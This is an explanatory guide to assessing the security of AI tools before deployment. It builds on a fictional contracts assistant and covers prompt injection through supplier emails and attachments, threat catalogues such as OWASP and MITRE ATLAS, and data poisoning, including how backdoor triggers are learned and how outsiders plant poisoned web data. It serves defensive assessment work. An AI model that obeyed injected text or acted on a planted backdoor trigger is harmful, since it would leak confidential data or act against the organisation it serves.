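# Security assessment of an organisation's AI tools before deployment: data poisoning, prompt injection and governance frameworks

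## What an organisation deploys when it adopts an AI tool

A pre-deployment security assessment examines and documents how someone could attack an AI tool, and ends in a decision to deploy, restrict or refuse the tool. Organisations need these assessments because they now connect language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to generate text, to their mail, documents, code and databases. A model with this access can leak a contract or send a damaging email, and an outsider may be able to make it do so. Two methods of attack matter most here. Data poisoning means planting malicious data where a model will learn from it, to change the model's behaviour. Prompt injection means getting a model to follow text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from the model's user or operator.

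The organisation that deploys an AI tool usually did not train the model and cannot inspect its training data. How much it can examine depends on what it has deployed. An AI tool consists of a model and the prompts, data, software and permissions through which an organisation uses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. The definition used here includes permissions because they determine how much damage is possible. For security purposes, a model that can only answer questions is a different tool from the same model with access to the company mailbox.

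### From model to agent

The core of a language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, developers run the model on billions or trillions of examples from across the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. For text, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). According to Bengio and colleagues, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Almost every organisation therefore starts with a model that someone else has developed.

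Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples to adapt a model to a task or style. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. A firm could assemble a set of that size from its own files.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can affect every later answer. Other parts of a tool change only the model's input. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the tool's builder places before each conversation, covering the model's task, its tone and what it must refuse. Retrieval fetches documents from a store and adds them to the input before the model answers, so a model whose training ended months ago can still quote a contract signed yesterday. A stored document affects only the answers for which the software fetches it.

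An agent is a model that acts through tools, in the narrower sense of functions that software makes available to it, for example to send mail, run commands or edit records. A language model produces only text, so it acts by making tool calls. The developer supplies a list of available functions, and the model writes a short structured text that names one of them and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software then parses that text, runs the function under an account with its own access rights, and adds the result to the model's input. The model continues from there, perhaps with another call. Because this software carries out the actions, the organisation can build checks into it that do not depend on the model behaving well.

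### The contracts assistant

Consider a fictional manufacturing firm that wants help with the emails its suppliers send about prices, delivery dates and renewals. It builds a contracts assistant. Before launch, the firm exports several years of past correspondence, pairs each supplier's message with the reply an employee sent, and uploads the pairs to an AI supplier. The AI supplier fine-tunes one of its own models on them and hosts the result. Once the assistant is live, each message takes this path:

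1. An email arrives in the purchasing mailbox. The firm's software copies the message and any attachments into the model's input, beneath the system prompt.
2. The model produces a tool call containing search terms. The software searches the contract store and adds the passages it finds to the input.
3. The model drafts a reply from the system prompt, the email and the contract passages together.
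4. The model produces another tool call, which either saves the draft for an employee or sends it. The software's account has the right to do both.
5. The software writes the email, the searches, the draft and the final action to a log.

Outsiders' text enters the system at three points. Suppliers wrote half of the correspondence in the fine-tuning set, drafted many of the contracts in the store, and write every incoming email. They don't need to break in, because the assistant's job is to process their text. The store also holds confidential material, such as prices agreed with competing suppliers, and the assistant can send this material outside the firm through its send function.

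### Four ways to acquire a tool

The firm in the example chose one of four common ways to adopt an AI tool. These differ in how much the organisation can inspect, though a contract with the supplier may allow more inspection than usual.

The simplest way to adopt an AI tool is to buy a finished product, such as a chat service or an assistant inside an office suite. The supplier chooses the model, writes the system prompt and runs the software. The customer decides who may use the product and which of its data to connect.

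| Weights | Training data | Prompts | Logs | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Only what the supplier publishes | Employees' own prompts; rarely the supplier's system prompt | Whatever the supplier shows to administrators | Yes, for each account and data source the customer connects |

An organisation can also build its own application on a supplier's model. The application sends each prompt to the supplier through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, and receives the model's output. The *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, includes several such cases, among them a hospital chatbot that gives general health advice and schedules appointments.

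| Weights | Training data | Prompts | Logs | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Only what the supplier publishes | Everything the organisation's software sends | Inputs, outputs and tool calls, if the organisation keeps them | Yes, in its own software |

The supplier can withdraw the model that such an application uses. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three for specialised variants, but says it may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the August 2025 version of GPT-5 from its API on 11 December. A tool built on that version needs another model by then, and security results for the old model may not hold for the new one.

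The contracts assistant uses a third route, a supplier's model fine-tuned on the customer's data. The firm knows what is in only the part of the training data that it chose itself, and it hands that part over to the supplier. ETSI warns in its guide that fine-tuning a pre-built model can involve sharing sensitive data with the provider.

| Weights | Training data | Prompts | Logs | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
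| No, the supplier keeps them | The fine-tuning examples in full; for pretraining, only what the supplier publishes | Everything the organisation's software sends | Inputs, outputs and tool calls, if the organisation keeps them | Yes, in its own software |

OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 active existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs. Models already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model, but a customer who finds a malicious example in its training set after January will be unable to remove it and retrain the model on that platform.

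Finally, an organisation can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and run it on its own machines. In another of ETSI's cases, a law firm combines such a model with its confidential casework. The firm need not send that casework to a model supplier.

| Weights | Training data | Prompts | Logs | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, the complete file | Any examples the organisation adds; otherwise only what the developer publishes | All | All, including the model's internal activity | Yes, in its own software and on its own machines |

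Developers who release a model's weights do not always release its training data. Bengio and colleagues call a model open source only if its essential components, such as source code and training data, are also public, under terms that let anyone use and modify them. Some open-weight models meet this definition, but many do not. Self-hosting therefore gives an organisation far more control over everything around the model, but the organisation often knows no more about the pretraining data than the buyer of a finished product does.

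### Two differences from ordinary software

Security reviewers tend to start by reading the code, which works for the software around the model. If the contracts assistant's mail function lets anyone on the internet trigger a reply, a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it.

The model has no such line, because its behaviour comes from training data and not from written rules. Suppose the assistant tends to accept 90-day payment terms that the firm always refuses. The tendency might come from the fine-tuning examples, from pretraining or from some interaction between the two. It is stored in the weights, which nobody can read like a program. Even an owner who hosts the model and has the complete file has only billions of unlabelled numbers. Reviewers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the model's behaviour in tests and any records of where its data came from.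 Repairs are also indirect and usually involve more training or a restriction in the surrounding software.

The other difference is how instructions reach the model. Databases were once highly vulnerable to attackers who typed commands into web forms, which the database then executed. Programmers can now prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's entry separately, so the database never interprets the entry as a command. Language models have no equivalent, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next token.

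The contracts assistant therefore receives the firm's rule against disclosing other suppliers' prices in the same stream of text as a sentence on page 14 of a supplier's attachment. Developers can make the model less likely to act on the attachment by marking which parts of the text are data and training the model to give the system prompt priority. David C describes such measures as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently make one.

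### Developer, system operator and data custodian

With several parties contributing to one tool, it is easy for each to assume that another has checked it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, sorts them by what they do:

- A developer creates or adapts a model or system.
- A system operator embeds a model or system in its own infrastructure, or maintains it there.
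- A data custodian controls the permissions on the data that a model or system uses, and the integrity of that data.

One organisation can hold several roles at once, and one tool can have several data custodians. The trade publication AI News gives the example of a financial firm that is both developer and system operator because it fine-tunes an open-source model to detect fraud.

The manufacturing firm holds all three roles. It is the system operator of the contracts assistant, the custodian of the correspondence and the contract store, and, because it adapted the model, a developer alongside the AI supplier. Managers who think of themselves as customers may overlook the developer role and the work it requires. Under the standard, for example, developers should document where training data came from, including fine-tuning data. The AI supplier cannot do this for the firm's old emails,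 since only the firm knows which mailboxes they came from and who could alter them.

### Security and safety

Security concerns harm that someone causes on purpose through or against a system, while safety concerns harm that occurs without an adversary. If the contracts assistant misreads a clause and tells a supplier the wrong notice period, that is a safety failure. If it gives the wrong period because the supplier hid an instruction in an attachment, that is a security failure, even though the firm sends the same incorrect email.

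The distinction matters mainly because the two need different tests. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use an example from communications engineering. A sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that the receiver can detect errors caused by noise on the line. But an attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match, so stopping the attacker requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, running the assistant on a thousand ordinary emails gives a fair estimate of how often it makes mistakes, but little indication of whether an attacker could find one email that works.

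Qi and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that some protective measures reduce accidental harm but still fall short against deliberate attack. A buyer who receives a supplier's safety results should therefore ask whether the testing included deliberate attacks on the model.

The distinction between safety and security is not always clear, and usage varies. Bengio and colleagues count malicious misuse under safety and reserve "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. Lin and colleagues also point out that a security breach can produce a safety failure, and a safety flaw can give an attacker an opening. For example, a supplier's automatic email footer might ask recipients to "reply with a full copy of the current agreement", and the assistant might comply. Nobody would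 have attacked the firm, but the assistant would have followed an outsider's text as an instruction, and an attacker could exploit the same weakness.

Security testers often report their results as an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define this as the fraction of attacks that a human or automated judge counts as successful, and show that its precise meaning varies between studies and even within them. The rate depends heavily on the unit testers count. Suppose they attack the contracts assistant in 20 scenarios, ten times each, and exactly one attempt succeeds in every scenario. The attack success rate is then 10% if they count attempts and 100% if they count scenarios. The rate also depends on what the judge counts as success. A tester who counts any draft containing a confidential price will report a higher rate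 than one who counts only the emails that the assistant sent.

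## What a security assessment before deployment covers

Even if the attack success rate is low, the manufacturing firm's decision whether to launch its contracts assistant still depends on what the assistant is for, what it can access, who might attack it and how much harm the firm will tolerate. The assessment presents these facts to someone with the authority to refuse the tool.

Most organisations already run reviews that sound similar to a security assessment. Suppose the contracts assistant has two faults. An instruction hidden in a supplier's attachment can make it disclose a competing supplier's prices by email. It also accepts 90-day payment terms whenever a certain phrase appears, because someone altered a few of the old emails in its fine-tuning set. Any one of five familiar reviews could miss at least one of these faults.

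In a penetration test, the firm pays specialists to break into its systems within an agreed scope, usually over days or weeks. Specialists who know language models might well find the attachment fault, but they would probably miss the altered emails, because the assistant behaves normally until the phrase appears and the test doesn't check where the training examples came from.

The AI supplier evaluates the safety of its model before release, for example by checking whether it helps with dangerous requests. Some suppliers also measure resistance to prompt injection. But the supplier runs these tests before the firm has fine-tuned the model or connected it to anything, so they don't cover risks such as altered emails in the firm's training data or leaks of its contract prices.

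A data-protection impact assessment examines the risks to individuals when an organisation processes their personal data. It would cover the names and phone numbers in the suppliers' emails. Prices and payment terms agreed between two companies are generally not personal data, so the two faults involving them could fall outside the assessment's scope.

In a supplier questionnaire, the firm asks the AI supplier about topics such as encryption, staff access and past incidents. The supplier describes its own practices, often without proof. It can't know who could edit the firm's mailboxes, or why the firm let the assistant send mail.

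A compliance audit compares an organisation's practices with a list of requirements. The auditor might confirm that the firm restricts access to the contract store and logs every search. The assistant could still leak prices, because it reads the store through a legitimate account.

The firm can use the results of all five as evidence in its assessment. A recent penetration test reduces the work needed on the mail server, and a good supplier's answers may be the only information available about how it hosts the model. The assessment adds an examination of the whole tool, as the firm will run it, against the attackers the firm faces.

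### The steps and the record each one leaves

Organisations divide the work differently, but a full assessment has eight steps. Each should produce a document that an uninvolved colleague could read and question.

1. Purpose and owner. The firm writes down what the assistant is for, what it must never do, and which manager answers for it. The prohibitions matter later. If nobody has written that the assistant must not disclose one supplier's prices to another, a tester has no agreed basis for calling a disclosure a failure. The record is a short statement of purpose that the owner signs.

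2. Inventory of components. This is a dated list of everything that makes up the tool: the exact model version, the system prompt, the fine-tuning set, the contract store, the mail connection, the software packages and the accounts. For each item it gives the version, the origin and the person responsible. When a supplier announces that it will withdraw a model, the inventory shows which tools need a new one.

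3. Data-flow map. The firm draws the path of a message from the mailbox to the reply, marking where outsiders' text enters and where information or actions leave. The security firm Citadelo advises mapping every place where untrusted content can reach the model, then deciding what the worst outcome would be if that content held malicious instructions. The exits are easy to undercount. Contract prices leave the assistant in outgoing mail, but they also travel to the AI supplier's servers in every prompt, and the log keeps a copy.

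4. Threat model. The firm states who might attack, what they can reach, what they want and what harm would follow. The record is a table like the one further below.

5. Checks and tests. Every threat in the table needs at least one. A check is an inspection, for instance of an account's permissions or a file's origin, while a test is an attack on the running tool. The record includes the configuration, the attempts and the raw outputs as well as the result, so that someone else can repeat the work.

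6. Safeguards. Where a check or test exposes a weakness, the firm changes the tool and tests again. It might remove the assistant's right to send mail, so that an employee has to press the button. The record links each safeguard to the threat it addresses and to the result of the retest.

7. Residual-risk decision. The owner receives a plain statement of what could still go wrong, and decides to deploy the tool, restrict it or refuse it. No outside body can supply the threshold. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), make no recommendation on how much risk is acceptable, because it depends so heavily on the use. The record is the signed decision, with reasons.

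8. Conditions for a new assessment. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells software for building internal applications, recommends repeating the tests after any new tool, data source or model version. The firm should add new permissions, new groups of users and any security incident. The record lists these conditions and names someone to watch for each, since a model supplier's notice of withdrawal may otherwise sit unread in an administrator's inbox.

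Assessors rarely complete the work in a single pass. A test may reveal a connection missing from the inventory, which changes the map and adds a threat. The effort should match the stakes. An afternoon might be enough for a tool that only summarises public web pages for one employee.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that approval in advance can work for agents. He told the security company ReversingLabs that a reviewer can approve ordinary software because its behaviour is fixed, whereas an agent produces its behaviour afresh on every run. Since nobody can approve behaviour that doesn't exist yet, he argues, organisations should concentrate on noticing failures quickly and correcting their causes. This is a good argument against treating a passed test as a guarantee, but it has less force against the rest of the assessment, because much of what the firm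 approves is fixed. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, said in the same article that a model's permissions can stay fixed even though its output varies. For example, the assistant cannot send mail on any run if its account lacks permission to do so.

### Choosing which threats to examine

A threat model that listed every conceivable attack would be useless, so the firm has to select. It can sensibly start with the most serious harm it could suffer, such as a leak of its confidential prices, and work backwards along the data-flow map to find who could cause that harm with access they have or could plausibly get. The resulting short list will reflect the firm's own circumstances, but it will have gaps because people think of the attacks they have already heard about. Three public catalogues help to fill those gaps.

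Vassilev and colleagues provide the most systematic of the three. They published the current edition of the NIST taxonomy in March 2025, and its use is voluntary. They classify each attack in five ways:

- the type of AI system, either predictive (such as a fraud detector) or generative (such as a language model)
- the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, for example training or deployment
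- the attacker's goal, in terms of the property of the system that the attacker wants to violate
- the attacker's capabilities and access
- the attacker's knowledge of how the system works and how its developer trained it

For generative systems, the taxonomy has four kinds of violation. An attacker can make the system unusable (availability), make it produce wrong results (integrity), extract information from it (privacy), or get round its restrictions to use it for harm (misuse). Supply chain attacks, such as tampering with a model before the customer receives it, form a separate category. The taxonomy lists indirect prompt injection, in which the malicious instruction sits in material that the model reads on someone's behalf, under availability, integrity and privacy. "Prompt injection" is therefore too vague an entry for a threat model. A hidden instruction could stop the contracts assistant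 from answering anyone, make it misquote a notice period, or extract a price, and these attacks need different tests and may need different safeguards.

MITRE, a non-profit US research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems modelled on its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. ATLAS sorts attacks into tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage (such as gaining initial access), and techniques, the ways to achieve them. It also includes mitigations and case studies. The catalogue grows quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 33 case studies for the September 2025 version, and Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 84 techniques and 42 case studies for November. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project that had contributed more than 45 techniques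 and sub-techniques by the time its latest phase ended in April 2026. MITRE now releases a new version every month, so a threat model should record which version it uses.

MITRE also grades techniques by maturity. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and "realised" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A firm with limited time for testing can start with the realised techniques.

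ATLAS can also show where a safeguard would do most good. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act without continuous human oversight, to ATLAS techniques to find chokepoints, the techniques attackers rely on. The contracts assistant's send function is an obvious chokepoint, since any attack that has to send an email out of the firm without an employee's help must use it. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends that teams assess ATLAS because, in its experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise.

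The best-known catalogue is the shortest. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit foundation known as OWASP (2026), published its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* in August. (LLM stands for large language model.) It ranks ten risks:

| 2026 rank | Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Untrusted text changes what the model does | 1 |
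| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The tool reveals confidential or personal data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The tool has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, so a bad output does damage | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A third party's model, dataset or software package contains a flaw or malicious change | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone manipulates the data from which the model learns or retrieves | 4 |
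| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Excessive use of the model brings down the service or runs up a huge bill | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | The output is wrong but credible, and a person or program acts on it | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Someone extracts the system prompt, tool descriptions or other text meant to stay hidden | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the index behind retrieval let someone plant documents or read other people's | 8 |
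| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software runs or displays the model's output without checking it | 5 |

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a text's meaning, which lets software search a document store by meaning as well as by exact words. OWASP called hidden context exposure "system prompt leakage" in 2025 and has since widened the category to cover everything the tool's builder puts in the model's input where users can't see it.

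The ten entries are different sorts of thing, and treating them as ten parallel attacks can confuse an assessor. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes OWASP's own diagram, which arranges them in three rings. Prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning are entry points in the outer ring. Excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and poor output handling are amplifiers, which make a successful entry worse. Disclosure, runaway consumption and misinformation are the impacts, at the centre. The leak in the contracts assistant would involve one entry from each ring, because a hidden instruction (injection) would make the assistant use its unnecessary right to send mail (excessive agency) to reveal a price (disclosure).

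The list covers only models that work as a component inside an application. For a model that calls tools, keeps a memory between sessions and has effects elsewhere, OWASP refers readers to a separate *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, which it first published in December 2025. The firm's contracts assistant sends mail, so its assessors need both lists.

### A threat model for the contracts assistant

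With the catalogues as a check against gaps, the firm might arrive at this table:

| Attacker | Access | Goal | Harm | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier negotiating a renewal | Sends emails and attachments | Learn competitors' prices | The firm breaks its confidentiality agreements and loses bargaining power | Send test messages that contain instructions; look for confidential prices in drafts and sent mail |
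| Criminal who controls a supplier's mailbox | Sends mail from a trusted address | Have the firm confirm new bank details | The firm pays the criminal | Confirm that the assistant cannot accept changes to payment details without an employee |
| Author of old correspondence | Wrote or altered emails in the fine-tuning set | Make the assistant accept bad terms when a chosen phrase appears | Unfavourable contracts | Trace where the examples came from and who could edit them; review replies that concede unusual terms |
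| Supplier that drafts contracts | Has documents in the contract store | Influence replies to other suppliers | Wrong or hostile messages in the firm's name | Test whether one supplier's documents can appear in answers to another |
| Intruder at the AI supplier | Reaches the hosted model and stored prompts | Copy correspondence or alter the model | Leak of the firm's negotiations | Review the supplier's evidence, the contract and how long it stores prompts |
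| Anyone with the mailbox address | Sends many long messages | Exhaust the budget | A large bill and unanswered suppliers | Confirm that spending and message limits work |

An attack by a supplier who wants competitors' prices deserves the most testing. Every supplier already has the access this attack requires and a commercial motive, and the firm can't take back a price once a competitor has read it. An intruder at the AI supplier could do more damage, but the firm can't test for one, so it has to rely on documents and contract terms and should record that its confidence is based on them.

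The table also shows how one change can address several threats. If an employee must approve every outgoing message, the assistant can no longer leak prices or confirm bank details by itself. But this safeguard does not address the spending limit, and it helps with the altered training emails only if the employee notices the bad terms. The firm would need to test how carefully employees still read drafts after reviewing dozens in a day.

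### Do experts overrate prompt injection?

The OWASP ranking uses two kinds of evidence, which differ on its top entry. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes alone. For 2026, votes carried 75% of the weight and records of real incidents carried 25%. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, then built classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) to read them. Of these records, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the project's leaders kept most of the weight on the votes because they didn't want one noisy year of data to overturn practitioners' judgement.

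Voters ranked prompt injection first, but on incident counts alone it would not have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The weighting in favour of votes did not guarantee that it would finish first overall. Sensitive information disclosure finished second, and votes and incidents agreed closely on it. If it came second on both measures and OWASP had simply averaged ranks, weighting votes at 0.75 and incidents at 0.25, disclosure would have scored 2. Prompt injection, eleventh at best on incidents, would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5 and lost, because the lower score wins. OWASP presumably used a finer measure than ranks, such as each risk's share of the votes, and voters must then have put prompt injection well ahead.

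OWASP attributes the gap to a "defence effect", in which teams work hard to block prompt injection, so few successful attacks reach public databases and the count understates the danger. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if experts overrated the risk. The people who vote on such lists spend their working days thinking about attackers. Some also have a commercial interest, and OWASP's announcement of the list (2026) names several companies that sell AI security among the project's sponsors. Advait Patel, a security engineer interviewed by ReversingLabs, noted that votes reflect what practitioners worry about, while incidents show what has caused harm.

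Disclosure incidents partly test OWASP's explanation. Organisations defend their confidential data at least as hard as they defend against prompt injection, so if defences keep prompt injection incidents out of the record, they should keep disclosure incidents out too. But the votes and the record agree on disclosure, which is evidence against OWASP's explanation, though not decisive. Leaks often happen without an attacker, for example when an employee pastes confidential data into a chat, and many countries require companies to report leaks of personal data. Disclosure would therefore still appear in the record however well organisations defend against attack.

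The explanation is also hard to reconcile with a comment by Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, the models' own resistance can't explain the low count. Both claims can be true only if other safeguards, such as human approval and narrow permissions, stop most successful injections from causing reportable harm. The low count would then reflect tools that already have such safeguards, and would be weak evidence about a new tool with untested safeguards, which is the kind a pre-deployment assessment examines.

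The way people record incidents could also lower the count of prompt injections, regardless of how good defences are or whether experts are biased. Vulnerability databases mainly list flaws in products with many users, so a successful attack on one firm's private assistant would seldom appear there, and the firm might never notice it. When a hidden instruction causes a leak, whoever writes the record may know only about the leak, in which case a classifier will file the incident under its result, disclosure, rather than its method, prompt injection.

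Settling the matter would require knowing how many tools are exposed to outsiders' text, how often attackers try to exploit them, and what share of attempts succeed with and without safeguards. A count of incidents includes none of these figures, so it is weak evidence for either side, and the manufacturing firm shouldn't drop prompt injection from its threat model on that basis. The firm's assistant reads outsiders' text all day and has permission to send mail. Those two facts should weigh more in its assessment than prompt injection's position in a general ranking.

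Misinformation shows the opposite pattern. Voters ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, and it rose from ninth to seventh overall. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) argues that voters still picture a user who believes a wrong answer, although software now also acts on model output. That may be right, but most wrong answers occur without an attacker. The incident record therefore mixes accidents with attacks, and an assessor can't use a risk's rank in it to measure how often attackers exploit that risk. The evidence is more consistent for excessive agency, which rose to third place based on both practitioners' votes and incidents. This supports removing permissions that a tool doesn't need.

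### How many organisations assess their AI tools

The main published figures come from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (January 2026). The share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37% in the 2025 survey to 64% in the 2026 survey. Of the organisations in the 2026 survey, 40% review their tools periodically, 24% assess them only once, and roughly a third have no process.

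The 2026 survey drew on 804 executives, academics, and civil-society and public-sector cybersecurity leaders in 92 countries, according to AB Magazine, an accountancy publication. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points on the 64%, far too small to explain a rise of 27 points. But people who answer a Forum survey on cybersecurity probably come from organisations that are larger and more attentive to security than most, so the share across all organisations may well be lower. Some of the rise could also reflect a change in who took part, unless the same organisations answered in both years.

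The answers are also self-reports. A respondent can truthfully claim to have an assessment process even if it is only a ten-question form, or if it covers official purchases but misses the tools that employees adopt on their own. Some may be inclined to give the answer that sounds responsible, given that 87% of respondents called AI-related vulnerabilities the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. The survey is reasonable evidence that security leaders now regard assessment as normal practice, but it can't show how thorough the assessments are. Measuring that would require more specific questions, such as when the organisation last produced a threat model or how many tools it restricted or refused in the past year.

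## How training data, document stores and agent memory are poisoned

One row of the manufacturing firm's threat model covers an attacker who altered old emails so that the contracts assistant accepts bad terms when a chosen phrase appears. This is data poisoning, and the attacker may have done it a year before launch without interacting with the running assistant.

Attackers poison data with different aims. The crudest is to degrade the model, so that its answers become useless in general or on one subject. Another is to bias its answers on some topic for everyone who asks. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, did this to small models with short passages that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. The most selective aim is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when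 the input contains a particular trigger. A tester who asks about cars might notice a bias towards Citroën, but one who doesn't know the trigger will probably see nothing wrong with a backdoored model.

### How a model learns a backdoor

When a model is trained to predict the next token, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce a penalty, usually −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Examples that the model predicts poorly therefore tend to cause the largest adjustments.

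Suppose the firm's fine-tuning set has 10,000 pairs of messages and replies, and someone has altered 200 of them. In each altered pair, the supplier's message contains an unusual phrase and the firm's reply accepts 90-day payment terms. In the other 9,800, the phrase never appears and the firm never accepts such terms. Training then goes roughly like this:

1. The model processes an altered pair. Because of the clean emails, it gives acceptance a low probability, so the penalty is high and the algorithm adjusts the weights towards acceptance.
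2. If this adjustment made acceptance more likely in every reply, the penalty on the clean emails would rise, and the algorithm would push the weights back.
3. An adjustment that raises the probability of acceptance only when the phrase is present lowers the penalty on the altered pairs and costs nothing on the clean ones. Adjustments of this sort accumulate.
4. After enough repetitions, the model accepts 90-day terms when it sees the phrase and refuses them otherwise.

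Acceptances make up only 2% of all the replies but 100% of the replies to messages with the phrase, so the model learns to accept when the phrase appears. It otherwise behaves as usual because it also trains on the clean emails, and they don't weaken the link because none of them shows the phrase followed by a refusal.

A trigger does not have to be a fixed phrase. In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe triggers that consist of a topic or a change of language, and prefer to think of a trigger as a pattern of conditions. For the contracts assistant, the trigger could be any renewal request that mentions a certain port, which no reader would find odd.

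### How an outsider reaches training data

Much of the early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do so.

One attack relies on expired web domains. Many large collections of captioned images are lists of web addresses, because the maintainers can't afford to store the images or lack the right to redistribute them. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years later. By then some site owners have let their domain names lapse, and whoever buys a lapsed name controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. They also bought a few such domains for each of ten datasets, served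 no images from them, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The other way is to edit a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into one of the periodic snapshots that model developers train on. The snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could work out when to make the edit. Volunteers revert most vandalism quickly, but the edit would stay in the snapshot even if they removed it from the site minutes later. From records of past edits, the researchers estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way. They made no edits themselves, and they concede that account bans and limits on the rate of editing would keep a real attacker well below that figure.

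The researchers looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack on two of the datasets and found none. The maintainers of six datasets have since published a cryptographic fingerprint of each original image, which lets a user reject any file that has changed. However, this check also rejects images that websites have resized or re-encoded for harmless reasons, which happens often. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints.

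Fingerprints don't help with ordinary web pages, which have no trusted original and change all the time. Graf and colleagues examined what an attacker could do with public comment sections. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and estimated three probabilities: that a page has a comment section (3.4%), that the software which extracts text from pages keeps a planted comment (71.9%), and that the page then passes the filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset (5.5%). Together these give

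0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the final dataset. Only about 6,500 of the 190,000 would have a comment section, and software can post that many comments. However, the researchers inserted their comments into stored copies, not live sites, where protection against automated posting would stop some of them. The 5.5% also comes from one open set of filters, and leading developers use their own, which may catch more or fewer.

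### How many poisoned documents it takes

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier researchers had usually described an attack by the percentage of the training data that the attacker controls, often 0.1%. This made large models seem safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would need more poisoned documents to reach the same percentage, eventually more than any outsider could plant.

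Souly and colleagues tested whether the success of a backdoor depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) from scratch, on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training sets and ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with the trigger and ended in random tokens. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

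They measured success by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text. A rise of 50 after the trigger marked a noticeable breakdown. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while with 100 the attack failed. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so for the largest model the arithmetic is:

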